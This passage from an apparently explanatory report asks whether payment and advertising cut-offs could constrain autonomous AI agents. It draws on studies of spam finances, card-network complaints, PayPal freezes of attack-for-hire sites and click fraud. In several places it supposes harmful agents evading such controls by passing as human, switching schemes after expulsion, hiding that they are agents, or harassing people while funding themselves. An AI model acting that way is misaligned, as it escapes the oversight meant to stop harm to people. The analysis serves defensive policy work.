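Enrolment would matter more if businesses refused agents without it. Some, including Amazon and JPMorgan, already block agents that can pay. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) measured how common refusal is by sending two programs, which both named themselves and their operator, to 555 websites of merchants that use one of two payment processors. At 105 of the sites (18.9%), neither program could read the home page. The share was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for retailers and 43% for the 35 travel sites. The researchers examined four large merchants more closely, and three of them refused the programs at the pages with their offers.

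These figures probably include general defences against bots as well as deliberate policies on shopping agents. They also show a problem with current refusals, which fall on agents that identify themselves. An agent working inside its user's ordinary browser sends the same identification as a person would. Its behaviour may give it away, but de Valois-Franklin and colleagues cite research in which websites' puzzles and other anti-bot challenges did not reliably stop such agents.

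The law is unsettled on whether an agent must identify itself. In August 2026 a federal appeals court threw out a preliminary injunction that a retailer had won against a shopping agent that worked inside its users' accounts. The dispute centred on the developer's decision not to identify the agent to the retailer's website.

Refusal could also fail because an agent needs only a few willing sellers. Refusal by shops and airlines would matter little to an agent that mainly buys computing from suppliers that accept cryptocurrency. Ling and colleagues point out that nothing on the blockchain shows who controls an x402 payment, so a seller who wanted to refuse unregistered agents would have to ask for a credential separately.

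Competing schemes are a further obstacle. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. An agent expelled from one scheme could then apply to another, unless the schemes share their records. Adams reports that Visa and Mastercard are working with Ant International, a payments company, on a shared "know your agent" protocol, but it has not yet been tested against expelled agents that try to switch schemes. Even if every shop refused an agent, this would restrict only what it buys. An agent that earns advertising money or sells reports would keep its income until its own bank, platform or customers refused it.

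### What financial rules require

Financial regulators mostly apply existing rules to the people and companies around an agent, as the UK's Financial Conduct Authority did in November 2026. Denton's proposals are not Bank of England policy.

Mao and colleagues reported in 2026 that no jurisdiction licensed AI agents as financial institutions. They expect the European Union's crypto-asset law, MiCA, to require licences for platforms that host agents' wallets. In the United States, the Treasury's financial crime agency, FinCEN, requires money transmitters to report suspicious transactions. Mao and colleagues suggest that agents moving money on a large scale could count as unregistered money transmitters.

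The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, places duties on businesses that transfer virtual assets for customers. Mao and colleagues conclude from its 2023 guidance that the company operating the agents' infrastructure should monitor the agents' payments and that the person deploying an agent should pass an identity check. Regulators do not have to accept this interpretation.

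It also assumes that such a company and such a person exist. An undirected agent that pays from its own self-custodied wallet has neither.

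## Spam: measuring where the money passes

The tests of agents' payment controls did not include anyone determined to evade them. Spammers were determined to evade such controls, and around 2010 a group of researchers, mostly in California, studied their finances in detail. The researchers measured how much spam earned, read the accounts of the shops it advertised, and traced customers' payments to particular banks. Like people who run an agent for illicit profit, these spammers relied on automation and had a reason to continue only while it made money.

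### What a million messages earned

Sending email costs so little that spam can be profitable even if almost nobody buys. Advertisers paid at least $250 to reach a thousand people by post, and about 2% of those people responded. A spammer could hire someone to send a million emails for under $80, but outsiders did not know how many sales those emails produced.

In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured how often spam led people to try to buy, by altering spam that criminals were already sending. They studied Storm, a botnet, which is a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Storm's master servers sent instructions through intermediate machines to the computers that did the mailing. The researchers infected eight machines of their own, which Storm then used as intermediates, and changed the web links in the instructions that passed through them.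 Recipients got the same spam, but the link now led to the researchers' copy of the advertised pharmacy's website. Visitors could fill a basket there, but the checkout returned an error, so the study counted attempts to buy, not completed sales.

Over 26 days, Storm assigned 347.6 million pharmacy emails to the computers behind those eight machines. About 82.7 million reached a mail server, 10,522 people visited the site, and 28 tried to buy something, or one for every 12.4 million emails assigned. The attempted purchases totalled $2,731.88, about $7.86 per million emails, and the spammer would probably have kept only half of that. Anyone paying $80 per million to send the emails would have lost most of their money, so Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's owners were sending the spam for themselves rather than for paying clients.

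The researchers' machines handled only about 1.5% of Storm's traffic. The sales come to about $3.5 million when scaled up to the whole botnet and a full year. The figure is rough, as the researchers stress, because it comes from one campaign and the count of 28 sales could easily have been 20 or 40 by chance.

In 2011, Kanich, Weaver and colleagues used a simpler method in *Show Me the Money*. Many shops number their orders in sequence, so the difference between the numbers of two test orders shows how many orders arrived in between. Seven pharmacy businesses together received more than 82,000 orders a month, and three sellers of counterfeit software more than 37,000. These totals include orders that never went through. Leaked records from two of the pharmacy businesses later showed that completed orders were 8% to 35% below the method's estimates.

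Filters have not ended spam, partly because sending it is cheap. If a filter blocks half the messages that now get through, sales also halve, but a spammer who owns a botnet can make up the loss by sending twice as many. Blocking the payment stops the sale after the customer has decided to buy, so sending more messages only brings more customers who cannot pay.

### Where a pharmacy's revenue went

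Most spammers were affiliates, who advertised shops run by someone else and earned a commission on each sale, typically 30% to 40%. The business that paid them, called an affiliate programme, supplied the websites, took the payments and arranged delivery.

McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *PharmaLeaks* (2012), analysed the internal records of three such programmes: GlavMed, SpamIt and RX-Promotion. The records cover more than $185 million in sales and became available after a feud between the owners led to hacking and leaks. The researchers had earlier bought from all three programmes and found all their orders in the records with the correct details, which is evidence that the leaked files were not forged.

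The fullest accounts are those of RX-Promotion, which took in $7.8 million over seven months of 2010.

| Use of revenue | Share |
|---|---|
| Commissions to affiliates | 38.1% |
| Drugs and delivery | 17.6% |
| Payment processing | 13.2% |
| Other direct costs | 1.9% |
| Indirect costs, such as staff, servers and marketing | 12.8% |
| Profit | 16.3% |

McCoy and colleagues think a profit of 10% to 20% was typical of successful programmes, and conclude that even a modest disruption could hurt them. The harm would depend on which costs fall along with sales. The next table applies RX-Promotion's percentages to a business that originally sold $100 of goods.

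| Loss of sales | Profit if all costs are fixed | Profit if only commissions fall with sales | Profit if all direct costs fall with sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $16 | $16 | $16 |
| 10% | $6 | $10 | $13 |
| 20% | −$4 | $4 | $10 |
| 50% | −$34 | −$15 | $2 |
| Loss that removes all profit | 16% | 26% | 56% |

The last column is the most realistic, because a programme that loses an order also avoids paying the commission and buying the drugs. On these figures, RX-Promotion could have lost more than half its sales before losing money, so a thin margin is weaker evidence of fragility than it seems. Much of the loss would fall on the affiliates, who could then send their customers to another programme.

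Losing a bank can also raise a pharmacy's costs. RX-Promotion went 12 weeks without card processing for controlled drugs, and it made a loss in at least one month because of lost sales, fines and higher average commissions. Payment processors also commonly held back 10% of a pharmacy's proceeds for up to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. With steady sales and a full 180-day hold, the money held back would come to 18 days' revenue, or about 110 days' profit at RX-Promotion's margin. The operators of GlavMed and SpamIt assumed that they might never receive the money held back from them.

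The same distinction between costs applies to AI agents. The agent in the worked example earned $40 a day against fixed costs of $30, so losing a quarter of its sales would remove its surplus. If $20 of the $30 were instead spent on running the model for each job, that part would fall with sales, and the agent could lose half its sales and still break even.

### Following spam links to the banks

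A spam business needs many suppliers, and a defender could put pressure on any of them. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues set out to find which suppliers would be hardest to replace.

The researchers collected 968.9 million web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010. Some came from anti-spam companies and others from infected computers the researchers monitored. Their software visited domains (registered website names) that accounted for 98% of the addresses. They then picked out the sites selling drugs, replica luxury goods and software, and grouped them by how similar their pages were. They found only 45 affiliate programmes and shop brands behind about 69,000 domains.

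One advertisement for Viagra shows how many suppliers a single sale could involve. The Grum botnet sent the email. The shop's domain came from a Russian registrar (a company that registers website names), and a server in China directed browsers to the shop's web server in Brazil. The payment page was on a computer in Turkey, a bank in Azerbaijan took the money, and the pills came from India.

Anyone can locate a shop's server by visiting the shop, but identifying its bank requires a purchase. The researchers therefore placed orders, each with a new prepaid Visa card. The card issuer gave them its transaction records, which identified the acquiring bank. They attempted 120 purchases, of which 76 were authorised, and 56 of those settled.

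The researchers counted 13 acquiring banks behind the 76 authorised purchases, although their list has 14 names. To estimate each bank's importance, they assumed that all the sites in a programme used the same bank, which was true of their purchases with two exceptions. They weighted each programme by the amount of spam that advertised it. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods.

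### Registrars, hosts and banks compared

Levchenko and colleagues compared three kinds of supplier by how concentrated the business was, how many alternatives existed, and what it cost to switch.

| Supplier | Concentration | Alternatives | Switching cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrar | One company registered almost 40% of the domains | About 900 accredited registrars | Under $1 for a new domain, bought in bulk |
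| Host | The largest served just over 10% of the sites | Thousands of companies and millions of infected computers | From about $30 a month |
| Acquiring bank | Three banks served over 95% of the goods | Few banks willing to accept high-risk sellers | Days or weeks, set-up fees and withheld proceeds |

Registrars were a weaker target than banks, even though domain registration was also concentrated. A spammer who lost a domain could buy another for less than a dollar, and spammers had quickly found ways around registrars' past actions. A merchant account took longer to replace because the bank, the card network and a payment processor all had to approve the seller. Some processors offered sellers the use of existing accounts, but the researchers could not find one that would do so in less than five days.

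The leaked internal records support this finding. GlavMed and SpamIt used 21 payment providers over the years, but three of them handled 84% of the revenue, and almost half never processed much. The records also show a weakness of test purchases, which identify the bank a shop is using but not the accounts it keeps in reserve. When one of the researchers' later orders failed, the programme promptly retried it through two other banks. Moving a payment between existing accounts is therefore much quicker than opening a new account, and losing one account may have little effect on a shop that has several.

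The 95% figure is also a share of spam, not of money. The highest-earning affiliate in the leaked records made $4.6 million, apparently by advertising on the web rather than by email. The test purchases all used Visa cards, so they could not reveal banks that handled only other payments.

A more basic limit is that the study measured concentration before anyone tried to use it against the spammers. The researchers kept placing orders for another four months, during which many programmes stayed with the same bank, most of those that moved chose another from the same small group, and only one new bank appeared. A shortage of willing banks would produce this pattern, but the researchers had closed no accounts and did not establish why the programmes moved. Their data could not show whether a shop that lost its bank would find another, disguise its sales or close. That became clearer only when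 brand owners began getting these shops' accounts shut down.

Levchenko and colleagues doubted that foreign banks would drop these customers quickly, or that the sales were illegal in the banks' countries. They proposed that US card issuers instead refuse certain kinds of purchase from a list of acquiring banks. A few test purchases could update the list faster than a shop could open a new account.

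The proposal relied on the codes that card networks use to record what a merchant sells. About 85% of the pharmacy purchases carried the correct code for a drugstore, perhaps because Visa imposed large fines for false ones. A similar list would be harder to apply to agents, because a code for computer software does not show whether an AI agent runs the shop or whether that agent does harm elsewhere.

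### Agents that sell to other software

The pharmacies needed cards only to collect money from the public, because ordinary shoppers relied on cards to pay. About 97% of orders at GlavMed and SpamIt came from the United States, Canada, Europe and Australia, and Visa and Mastercard together handled 90% of the revenue. Affiliates typically received their commissions through online transfer services such as WebMoney, which offered near-anonymity.

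An agent that sells code or data to other software may not need card payments at all. The average order at the two pharmacy programmes was between $115 and $135, whereas Harvey reports in *Who Pays the Agent?* that 76% of x402 payments are below 30 cents. Coinbase and two other companies with an interest in such payments helped produce that industry report. The fixed fee on a card payment is roughly 30 cents, so a seller charging a few cents could not afford to take cards even if a bank approved it. But an agent that does $200 programming jobs for small businesses may well have customers who insist on paying by card or through a marketplace, which would leave it about as exposed as the pharmacies were.

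Sellers that use x402 might have an equivalent of the three banks, most obviously the facilitators, which submit payments to the blockchain. Ling and colleagues found that the largest facilitator on Solana handled 67.7% of settlements there, slightly more than the leading facilitator's share on Base. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, tested 15 facilitators that together accounted for 99% of x402 transactions.

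The other two tests point the opposite way, so facilitators resemble the spammers' registrars more than their banks. Ling and colleagues identified 30 facilitators on Base, and the protocol lets a seller switch between them. Market shares can also change quickly. By January 2026, a facilitator called Dexter had overtaken Coinbase, with nearly half of daily transactions, according to *Coinbase Dexter PayAI and DayDreams Lead X402 Transactions With Major Market Share*, a news item on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. The concentration may also be a poor guide to ordinary sellers, since two operators and one burst of self-payments produced about 65% of settlements on Base.

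Circle has a stronger position because it issues the token used in nearly all x402 payments. But a bank must approve a merchant before the first sale, while anyone can receive Circle's token at a new address without approval. Circle can freeze that address only after somebody has connected it to the offender.

Leaving an address also costs less than leaving a bank, because nobody can force a refund of an x402 payment and so nobody needs to hold back part of the seller's income to cover disputes. An agent that moves its balance in time loses nothing, and its server can give buyers the new address the next time they ask for a price. Switching to a different token would be harder, because buyers would need to hold it too.

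## Before-and-after studies of payment cut-offs

From 2011 brand owners and card networks worked together to try to close the accounts of spam-advertised shops, and PayPal later took similar action against sites that sold cyberattacks. Researchers were already tracking the sellers, so they could compare what happened before and after. Most sellers of counterfeit software stopped trading, at least for some months. Online pharmacies mostly moved to other banks, and the best-documented site selling attacks lost about half its income but stayed in business.

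### How a complaint closes an account

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes the procedure. An investigator working for a brand owner buys a counterfeit product online. The card network uses the record of that purchase to find the acquiring bank and tells the bank to deal with the merchant. According to the security blog KrebsOnSecurity (2012), the bank can contest the complaint, but otherwise it must prevent further sales of the same kind or pay fines that rise with each violation.

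No court takes part, and the law where the bank operates doesn't matter, because the networks' contracts forbid sales that are illegal in the buyer's country. This removed one of the difficulties that Levchenko and colleagues had expected with foreign banks.

In 2011 Visa raised its fines and classed online pharmacies as high-risk merchants. Banks needed $100 million in equity capital to take on new internet merchants in that class. The manager of one pharmacy programme said on a Russian-language forum that, from November 2011, merchants were paying a $25,000 fine for every website that offered certain branded drugs. Visa did not comment on the study or the fines.

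A seller that loses its account may also lose its holdback, the share of sales (commonly 10%) that the bank keeps for up to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. After a complaint of criminal activity, the seller might get none of it back, and McCoy and colleagues report that the forfeited sum could exceed $1 million.

The holdback makes losing an established account much more expensive than losing a new one. If the agent in the worked example took all of its $40 a day by card on these terms, its bank would hold $28 after a week and $720 after 180 days, which is more than three times the agent's $200 reserve.

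### What sellers did after losing an account

Over two years, McCoy and colleagues tried to place 676 orders with 40 affiliate programmes, 25 selling drugs and 15 selling counterfeit software. The card issuers authorised 429 of the orders, and their records identified the merchant account behind each one. The researchers also learned the dates of about 170 complaints by brand owners against these programmes. In all but a handful of cases, the merchant account stopped appearing within 30 days of a complaint.

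For every account that went out of use, the researchers then looked at what happened to their next order from the same programme.

| Next order from the same programme | Account lost without a complaint | Account lost after a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 67 (36%) | 5 (10%) |
| Went through a different bank, on an account already seen | 20 (11%) | 13 (27%) |
| Went through a different bank, on a new account | 64 (35%) | 20 (42%) |
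| No later order succeeded | 34 (18%) | 10 (21%) |
| Total | 185 | 48 |

Complaints drove sellers away from their banks. After a complaint, 69% of the next orders went through a different bank, compared with 45% otherwise, and very few sellers stayed with the same bank. But complaints hardly changed how often sellers stopped taking payments. Of the 48 accounts with complaints, 10 had no later successful payment, compared with about 9 expected at the rate for accounts without complaints.

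The accounts in the middle column had also closed, perhaps because customers disputed too many charges or the bank became nervous. The table therefore compares two ways of losing an account and can't show how a seller would have done if it had kept one. The last row probably exaggerates the number of failures in both columns, because accounts lost near the end of the study had little time to reappear and some sellers had learned to recognise and refuse test orders.

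The difference between accounts with and without a complaint was in opposite directions for the two trades. Among software sellers, 6 of 16 accounts (38%) had no successor after a complaint, compared with 8 of 44 (18%) without one. Among pharmacies, 4 of 32 accounts (13%) had no successor after a complaint, compared with 26 of 141 (18%) without one. Among the accounts with complaints, three fewer without a successor would have removed the difference for software, and two more would have removed it for pharmacies. These numbers are too small to show that complaints ruined the software sellers or helped the pharmacies.

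A seller that moved to another bank still lost orders during the switch and probably forfeited its holdback at the old bank, but neither loss appears in the table.

### Why relentless pursuit worked on software sellers

The sellers themselves provide better evidence for the software campaign. In November 2011 a large software maker began complaining about all the programmes that sold counterfeit software, and it complained again whenever one of them obtained a new account. One programme told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it would close while it looked for another. A participant on an underground forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" ("OEM" was the trade's name for counterfeit software), and wrote a week later that all the programmes had closed.

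McCoy and colleagues attribute this to the campaign's persistence. Even a bank that specialises in risky merchants has no reason to accept one that will bring a new complaint within weeks. The seller might also lose each account before earning back the cost of opening it.

An unrelated Baltic banking crisis also hurt these sellers. In the same month as the campaign, it affected one of the four banks that had handled almost all of their payments. Two programmes survived by removing the complaining company's products. Their banks kept them as customers while they went on selling counterfeits of other brands, because only a brand's owner could complain about its misuse.

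The pressure on pharmacies was less complete. There were more of them, they made more money, and brand owners complained about only some of their accounts. A mid-sized programme called PharmCash had one account at a bank in Mauritius and one at a bank in Georgia when complaints arrived in November 2011. Both accounts went out of use within two months, and PharmCash opened a new one at each bank. After more complaints, it moved to two banks in China.

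Other pharmacies had prepared for such losses. 33Drugs used existing accounts at four banks during the same period. This costs more than using one bank, but an enforcer has to close several accounts at about the same time to cut off payments.

The two trades differed in size, profit and choice of banks as well as in how thoroughly brand owners pursued them. The brand owners' persistence most plausibly explains the different results, but nobody tested it separately. eWeek's *Fake Antivirus Declines After June Raids Shut Down Credit Card Payments* (2011) reports that one security company counted 60% fewer new incidents of fake antivirus software after raids that summer. Raids can disrupt the people running a scheme as well as its payments, so the cause of this decline is also unclear.

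To use the software campaign's method against harmful AI agents, an enforcer would need a nearly complete list of the agents and someone entitled to complain. The software maker had about 15 programmes to watch, was losing sales to them, and could complain as a trademark owner. A person harassed by an agent would have no trademark claim on which to base a complaint.

### How sellers adapted

Some sellers tried to keep investigators out by telephoning new customers or asking for identity documents. This lost them sales, because genuine customers disliked the checks too. An affiliate of one pharmacy programme that demanded photo identification reported that only about 10% of orders were going through. Other pharmacies replaced branded drugs with generic ones so that brand owners would have no grounds to complain, although fewer customers knew the generic names.

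Sellers also began to disguise what they sold. When the study began in 2010, banks gave close to 90% of pharmacy payments the correct merchant code. After Visa named those codes in its new rules, almost half of the payments over the study's last eight months carried a false code, such as the one for cosmetics or groceries. In the last two months, nearly 70% did. Some programmes ran their sales through an unrelated company's account. These arrangements tended not to last, because many banks close such accounts as soon as they learn of them, and anyone can report one.

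If a policy required banks to label payments involving AI agents, the labels would be most accurate before they had any consequences. Once banks began refusing labelled sellers, AI agents would have a reason to pass as human.

Switching to another payment rail worked badly. Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, wrote in a comment on KrebsOnSecurity that sales fell to roughly a tenth when programmes lost Visa and Mastercard, because American shoppers would not use the alternatives. He said the exceptions were highly motivated buyers, such as people paying a ransom or seeking the painkiller oxycodone.

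Sellers could later buy evasion as a service. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) describes intermediaries that obtain card processing for counterfeiters and share lists of suspected test buyers. McCoy still considered payments a good target two years later, according to APWG's *New York University Scientists Trace Cybercrime Banking Networks*. *Zombie Transaction Launderers* (2023), by LegitScript, which sells compliance services, warns that merchants who have lost an account often return and spread their sales across several processors.

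Closing accounts also achieves little if the bank will take the seller back. Luxury brands hired McCoy to trace more than 300 purchases of counterfeit goods, and he traced 97% of them to three large Chinese banks, an even higher concentration than he had found among the spammers' banks. But Michigan Public's *How Major Chinese Banks Help Sell Knock-Offs* (2016) reports that after Visa passed on complaints and the banks closed the accounts, the sellers reappeared, often at the same web address and with the same bank. Visa's fines ranged from $5,000 to $200,000, and McCoy thought Visa could not press harder because these banks gave it access to a huge market.

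The number of closures is therefore a poor measure of success. An industry group told the Los Angeles Times (2015) that it had helped shut more than 4,900 payment accounts, serving 200,000 counterfeit websites, since 2012. It is impossible to tell how much trade that prevented without knowing how many of the sellers opened new accounts. BuzzFeed News' *Two-Card Monte* adds that banks usually pass their fines on to the merchants, who may treat them as a cost of doing business.

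### A ban on a whole trade

Enforcers can avoid tracing individual accounts if payment companies agree to refuse every seller of a certain kind. In March 2005 the major card companies and PayPal agreed with US authorities to refuse payments to online cigarette shops, many of which avoided taxes and sold to minors.

Ribisl, Williams and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of State and Federal Government Agreements*, compared the shops' websites before and after the ban. The share advertising payment by card or PayPal fell from 99.2% in January 2005 to 37.4% a year later, while the share accepting cheques or money orders rose from 36.4% to 78.3%. Many customers did not switch to these other payment methods. Average monthly visitors to the 50 most popular sites before the ban fell from about 36,000 per site to about 11,000 by autumn 2005, when private delivery companies also began refusing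 cigarettes.

Some of those 50 sites would have lost visitors anyway. The researchers chose them for being popular just before the ban, and 45% of the shops identified in January 2004 had closed a year later. But traffic to the 50 had been steady over the previous year, and after the ban it fell at nearly all of them, including those that stayed open. It is less clear how much the whole trade shrank. The number of shops rose from 664 to 762 in the year of the ban, before dropping to 497 in 2007, and the traffic figures leave out the new shops and count visits rather than purchases.

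A general refusal to serve AI agents might have a similar effect on agents that sell to the public. But a cigarette shop has to advertise cigarettes, whereas an agent that sells market reports does not have to reveal that it is an agent.

### PayPal and the sellers of cyberattacks

Some sites sell denial-of-service attacks, which knock a website or a person's internet connection offline with a flood of traffic. Their PayPal accounts are much quicker to replace than a pharmacy's merchant account, so these sites are a closer comparison for software that can open accounts quickly. Customers usually paid them $10 to $300 a month.

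Karami, Park and McCoy (2016), in *Stress Testing the Booters*, found 60 attack sites that accepted PayPal and monitored them from April to late July 2014. Their software started a purchase on each site, read the seller's account identifier from the PayPal page and left without paying. After about six weeks, the researchers began reporting the accounts to PayPal, which investigated them and froze those that broke its rules. The main analysis covers 23 sites that could take PayPal payments at least half the time before the reporting began.

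After the reports began, the average life of a site's PayPal account fell from 7.84 days to 3.07 days. Before the reports, 70–80% of the sites could take PayPal payments on a given day. This dropped to about 50% within a day or two and later to about 10%, then varied between 10% and 30%. Seven sites closed. One told its customers that PayPal's freezes had forced its owners to pay for servers with their own money.

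The reports very likely caused the outages, given the timing and how large and sudden the fall was. It is less certain that they caused all seven closures, since the researchers had no similar sites that PayPal left alone to compare. The study also covered only about seven weeks after the reports began, and Karami and colleagues did not know whether the effect would last.

Two sites avoided long outages by replacing accounts very quickly. One used 22 accounts over the 47 days, and they lasted 1.8 days each on average, enough to cover roughly 40 days. But sites could still lose payments they had taken, because every freeze could trap whatever money was left in the account.

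Most of the surviving sites turned to other payment methods, such as Bitcoin. Leaked and published records suggest that they lost customers as a result. At Lizard Stresser, which accepted only Bitcoin, fewer than 2% of registered users bought a subscription, compared with 15% and 23% at two sites that took PayPal. Lizard Stresser had been in the news, so many of its users may have signed up only out of curiosity. However, 42 of its 225 support requests came from people asking to pay by PayPal. Karami and colleagues also point out that sites kept opening PayPal accounts that they expected to lose, which would make little sense if Bitcoin had worked equally well.

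Many attack sites were about as small as an AI agent's business might be. One, Asylum, earned $35,382 in 18 months, or about $65 a day, and 99.4% of it came through PayPal. A dedicated card account would have cost between $25,000 and $50,000 in capital, fees and potential fines. Small sellers like this depend on whichever payment company will serve them cheaply, which gives that company a lot of power over them as long as their customers want to pay through it.

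### What vDOS earned and lost

Karami and colleagues could see whether a site was able to take payments but not how much money it lost. The hacked database of another site, vDOS, contains that information. Brunt, Pandey and McCoy found in *Booted* that vDOS earned more than $597,000 over two years from 915,000 attacks.

PayPal's action against vDOS took effect in mid-August 2015. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2017), which quotes the study at length, vDOS's PayPal income that month was $12,458 below its average for the previous five months, while its Bitcoin income rose by $6,360.

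| Source | Monthly average before | August 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| PayPal | $28,523 | $16,065 |
| Bitcoin | about $9,000 | about $15,300 |
| Both | about $37,500 | about $31,400 |

Bitcoin thus replaced about half of the lost PayPal income. Their combined income fell only 16% in the first month, but the cut-off took effect halfway through that month. In September, vDOS took $18,167 through other card processors. Most of them soon dropped it, probably because they learned what it sold, and by June 2016 this income had shrunk to $1,700. Total monthly revenue fell from a peak of over $42,000 in the month before PayPal acted to just over $20,000 in the last full month on record.

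By then nearly all the money was probably in Bitcoin, so Bitcoin income had probably roughly doubled. Few of the old PayPal customers seem to have contributed to this increase. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy found in *Undermining Cybercrime* that users who had paid through regulated companies were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin. The increase may have come mainly from new customers, or from existing Bitcoin users who spent more.

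An anonymous commenter on KrebsOnSecurity objected that PayPal had been freezing the owners' accounts for years, so they had never received much of the PayPal money and $20,000 in Bitcoin was an improvement. The commenter offered no records to support this. If the claim is right, the revenue figures overstate what the cut-off cost the owners, but the cut-off still reduced the number of paying customers.

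vDOS's attacks fell along with its revenue. It launched slightly under 100,000 attacks in its highest recorded month and slightly under 60,000 in the last month with attack data. The database is missing some attack records, and the study did not follow customers who left. Some of those customers may have bought attacks from a rival, so total attacks on the internet may have fallen by less than 40,000 a month.

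vDOS stayed in business after the cut-off because its costs were so low that it could still make a profit on half its revenue. It closed in September 2016, when Israeli police arrested the two young men who allegedly ran it.

### Agents with quick accounts and software customers

Such a loss would be harder for most AI agents to absorb than it was for vDOS, because they pay for computing. If the agent in the worked example lost half of its $40 daily income, it would fall $10 short of its running costs every day and use up its $200 reserve in 20 days. An agent with almost no computing costs would be more like vDOS, in that a bank could reduce its income but not easily push it below its costs.

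How quickly an agent can replace an account depends on the kind of account. Savage (2013) lists having to open an account in person among the burdens of changing banks, and software can't do that without a human helper. Online payment services are easier to join, and an agent could fill in applications at any hour. But even if the invented agent replaced its accounts as quickly as the busiest attack site did, and had no money trapped by freezes, it would break even only if each new account cost less than about $12. A stolen or borrowed identity that passes an identity check may well cost more than that.

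Finding the agent's account could be easier than finding a pharmacy's bank. A server that sells through x402 sends its payment terms to any program that requests them, so a monitor could record the address without buying anything, much as Karami and colleagues' software did with PayPal. Getting someone to act on the address would be harder, because PayPal froze accounts that broke its rules, whereas Circle's policy requires a legal obligation or a threat to the security of its network before it freezes an address.

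The Bitcoin results probably apply least well to AI agents. Attack sites and pharmacies lost sales because their customers were people who found an unfamiliar payment method inconvenient. If the invented agent lost its marketplace and kept half of that income through cryptocurrency, as vDOS did at first, it would earn $25 a day and could last 40 days on its reserve. If its customers were programs that already held stablecoins, it might keep nearly all of the income. But a program whose owner has given it only a card depends on the card networks as much as its owner does.

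Attacks also fell because they were what vDOS sold, so every customer who left reduced the harm the site did. An agent that sells honest market reports and harasses people on the side could lose half its customers and still harass as many people as before, as long as it could pay for its server.

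## Click fraud and exclusion from advertising networks

A website funded by advertising takes no payments from its readers, so banks cannot cut off its income by declining their cards. Advertisers pay it through a chain of companies that sell the space on its pages. Any of these companies can stop dealing with the site, but each also earns a share of what the advertisers pay. Their handling of click fraud, which means generating false ad views or clicks to collect payment for them, shows how well they police activity that earns them money.

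### An advertising dollar on its way to a website

*Characterizing Large-Scale Click Fraud in ZeroAccess* (Pearce, Dave and colleagues, 2014) describes how search engines also place their advertisers' ads on other companies' websites, known as publishers. An advertiser pays only when somebody clicks. The search engine typically keeps 30% of the price and gives the publisher 70%, and the publisher may pass the ads on to smaller sites and split its portion with them. If the publisher also keeps 30% of what it receives (an assumption for illustration), a $1 click earns the search engine 30 cents, the publisher 21 cents and the smaller site 49 cents. A false click earns them the same amounts, and only the advertiser loses money.

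The search engine often doesn't know that the small site exists. Pearce and colleagues followed clicks through as many as 13 web domains, and no company could see all the payments along the way. An intermediary can mix false clicks with honest ones from other sites until its traffic looks normal, and the researchers suspect that many do so knowingly. An advertising intermediary earns a share of every false click that nobody notices, whereas an acquiring bank that accepts a dishonest merchant may have to pay the refunds itself.

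Most banner and video ad space is sold by auction. When someone opens a page, the browser contacts an ad exchange, which invites bids from companies that buy space for advertisers (Bashir, Arshad and colleagues, *A Longitudinal Analysis of the ads.txt Standard*). Bidders have a few milliseconds to respond, and the winner's ad appears on the page. The winner may be another exchange that resells the space in a further auction, so the chain of resales can grow long.

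Botnet operators can send infected computers to their own websites, or they can sell the visits to other publishers, who resell them to ad networks and hope nobody notices (*Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2016)). Auctions also make domain spoofing possible, where a seller claims to offer space on a well-known site such as CNN, but the ad appears on a worthless page or nowhere at all.

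Ad networks can reduce the profit from click fraud without identifying the culprit by using "smart pricing", which charges advertisers less for clicks from a publisher whose visitors seldom buy anything. For example, if two publishers each send 100 real visitors, 10 of whom buy, and one publisher adds 100 false clicks, its buying rate falls from 10% to 5% and the network halves its price per click. At a normal price of $1, advertisers pay $100 for the honest publisher's 100 clicks and $100 for the other's 200, so in this idealised case the false clicks earn nothing.

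### ZeroAccess

ZeroAccess was a botnet with an estimated 1.9 million infected computers in August 2013. It carried two programs for click fraud. One opened web pages in a hidden browser window and clicked on the ads. The other waited until the computer's owner clicked on a search result, then took them to an advertiser's site instead. The second was much harder to detect because the visitor was a real person who might buy something.

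On 5 December 2013, Microsoft and Europol seized the servers that directed both programs. The infected computers could still communicate with one another, so the operators sent new server addresses through those connections, and some of the clicking resumed within hours. The next day they stopped all of it with an update that contained the words "WHITE FLAG". In March 2014 they restarted the automatic clicking without the search hijacking, and it was still running in August. Dark Reading's *ZeroAccess Click-Fraud Botnet Back In Action Again* later reported that the botnet had resumed activity on a smaller scale after six months of inactivity.

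Pearce and colleagues used the botnet's sudden stop and restart to identify sellers of advertising traffic that depended on it. One of the largest ad networks gave them its click records for nine days around the seizure. They looked for sellers whose clicks came largely from parts of the internet with infected computers and collapsed at the hour of the seizure. Some sellers' clicks also jumped when the new addresses went out. An honest seller's traffic can collapse too, for example when an advertiser's budget runs out, so the researchers inspected about 2,000 candidates by hand and could confidently link only 54 to the botnet.

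Those 54 sellers accounted for more than 100,000 clicks a day. Pearce and colleagues doubled this figure to allow for less certain cases in the same network, then multiplied it by five because only about a fifth of a sample of the botnet's ad clicks had passed through that network. At 10 cents a click, the resulting million clicks cost advertisers about $100,000 a day, which the researchers call a best guess. The botnet's operators received an unknown share of that money. Even the full amount is only about five cents a day for each infected computer.

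Smart pricing reduced the sellers' income. Visitors from the 54 sellers were up to three times less likely to buy than visitors from a random sample of sellers, and the network discounted their clicks accordingly. But a botnet's owner doesn't pay for the computers or the electricity, so fraud can still be profitable when the clicks are heavily discounted.

The seizure interrupted both the clicks and the income from them, and the operators' later version was less sophisticated. However, the seizure targeted the botnet's servers. The click records end the day after it, so they provide no evidence of what the botnet's owners would have done if the ad network had instead expelled the 54 sellers and the servers had kept running. Pearce and colleagues expect that a little-known publisher could rejoin the network through a different intermediary.

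### Methbot

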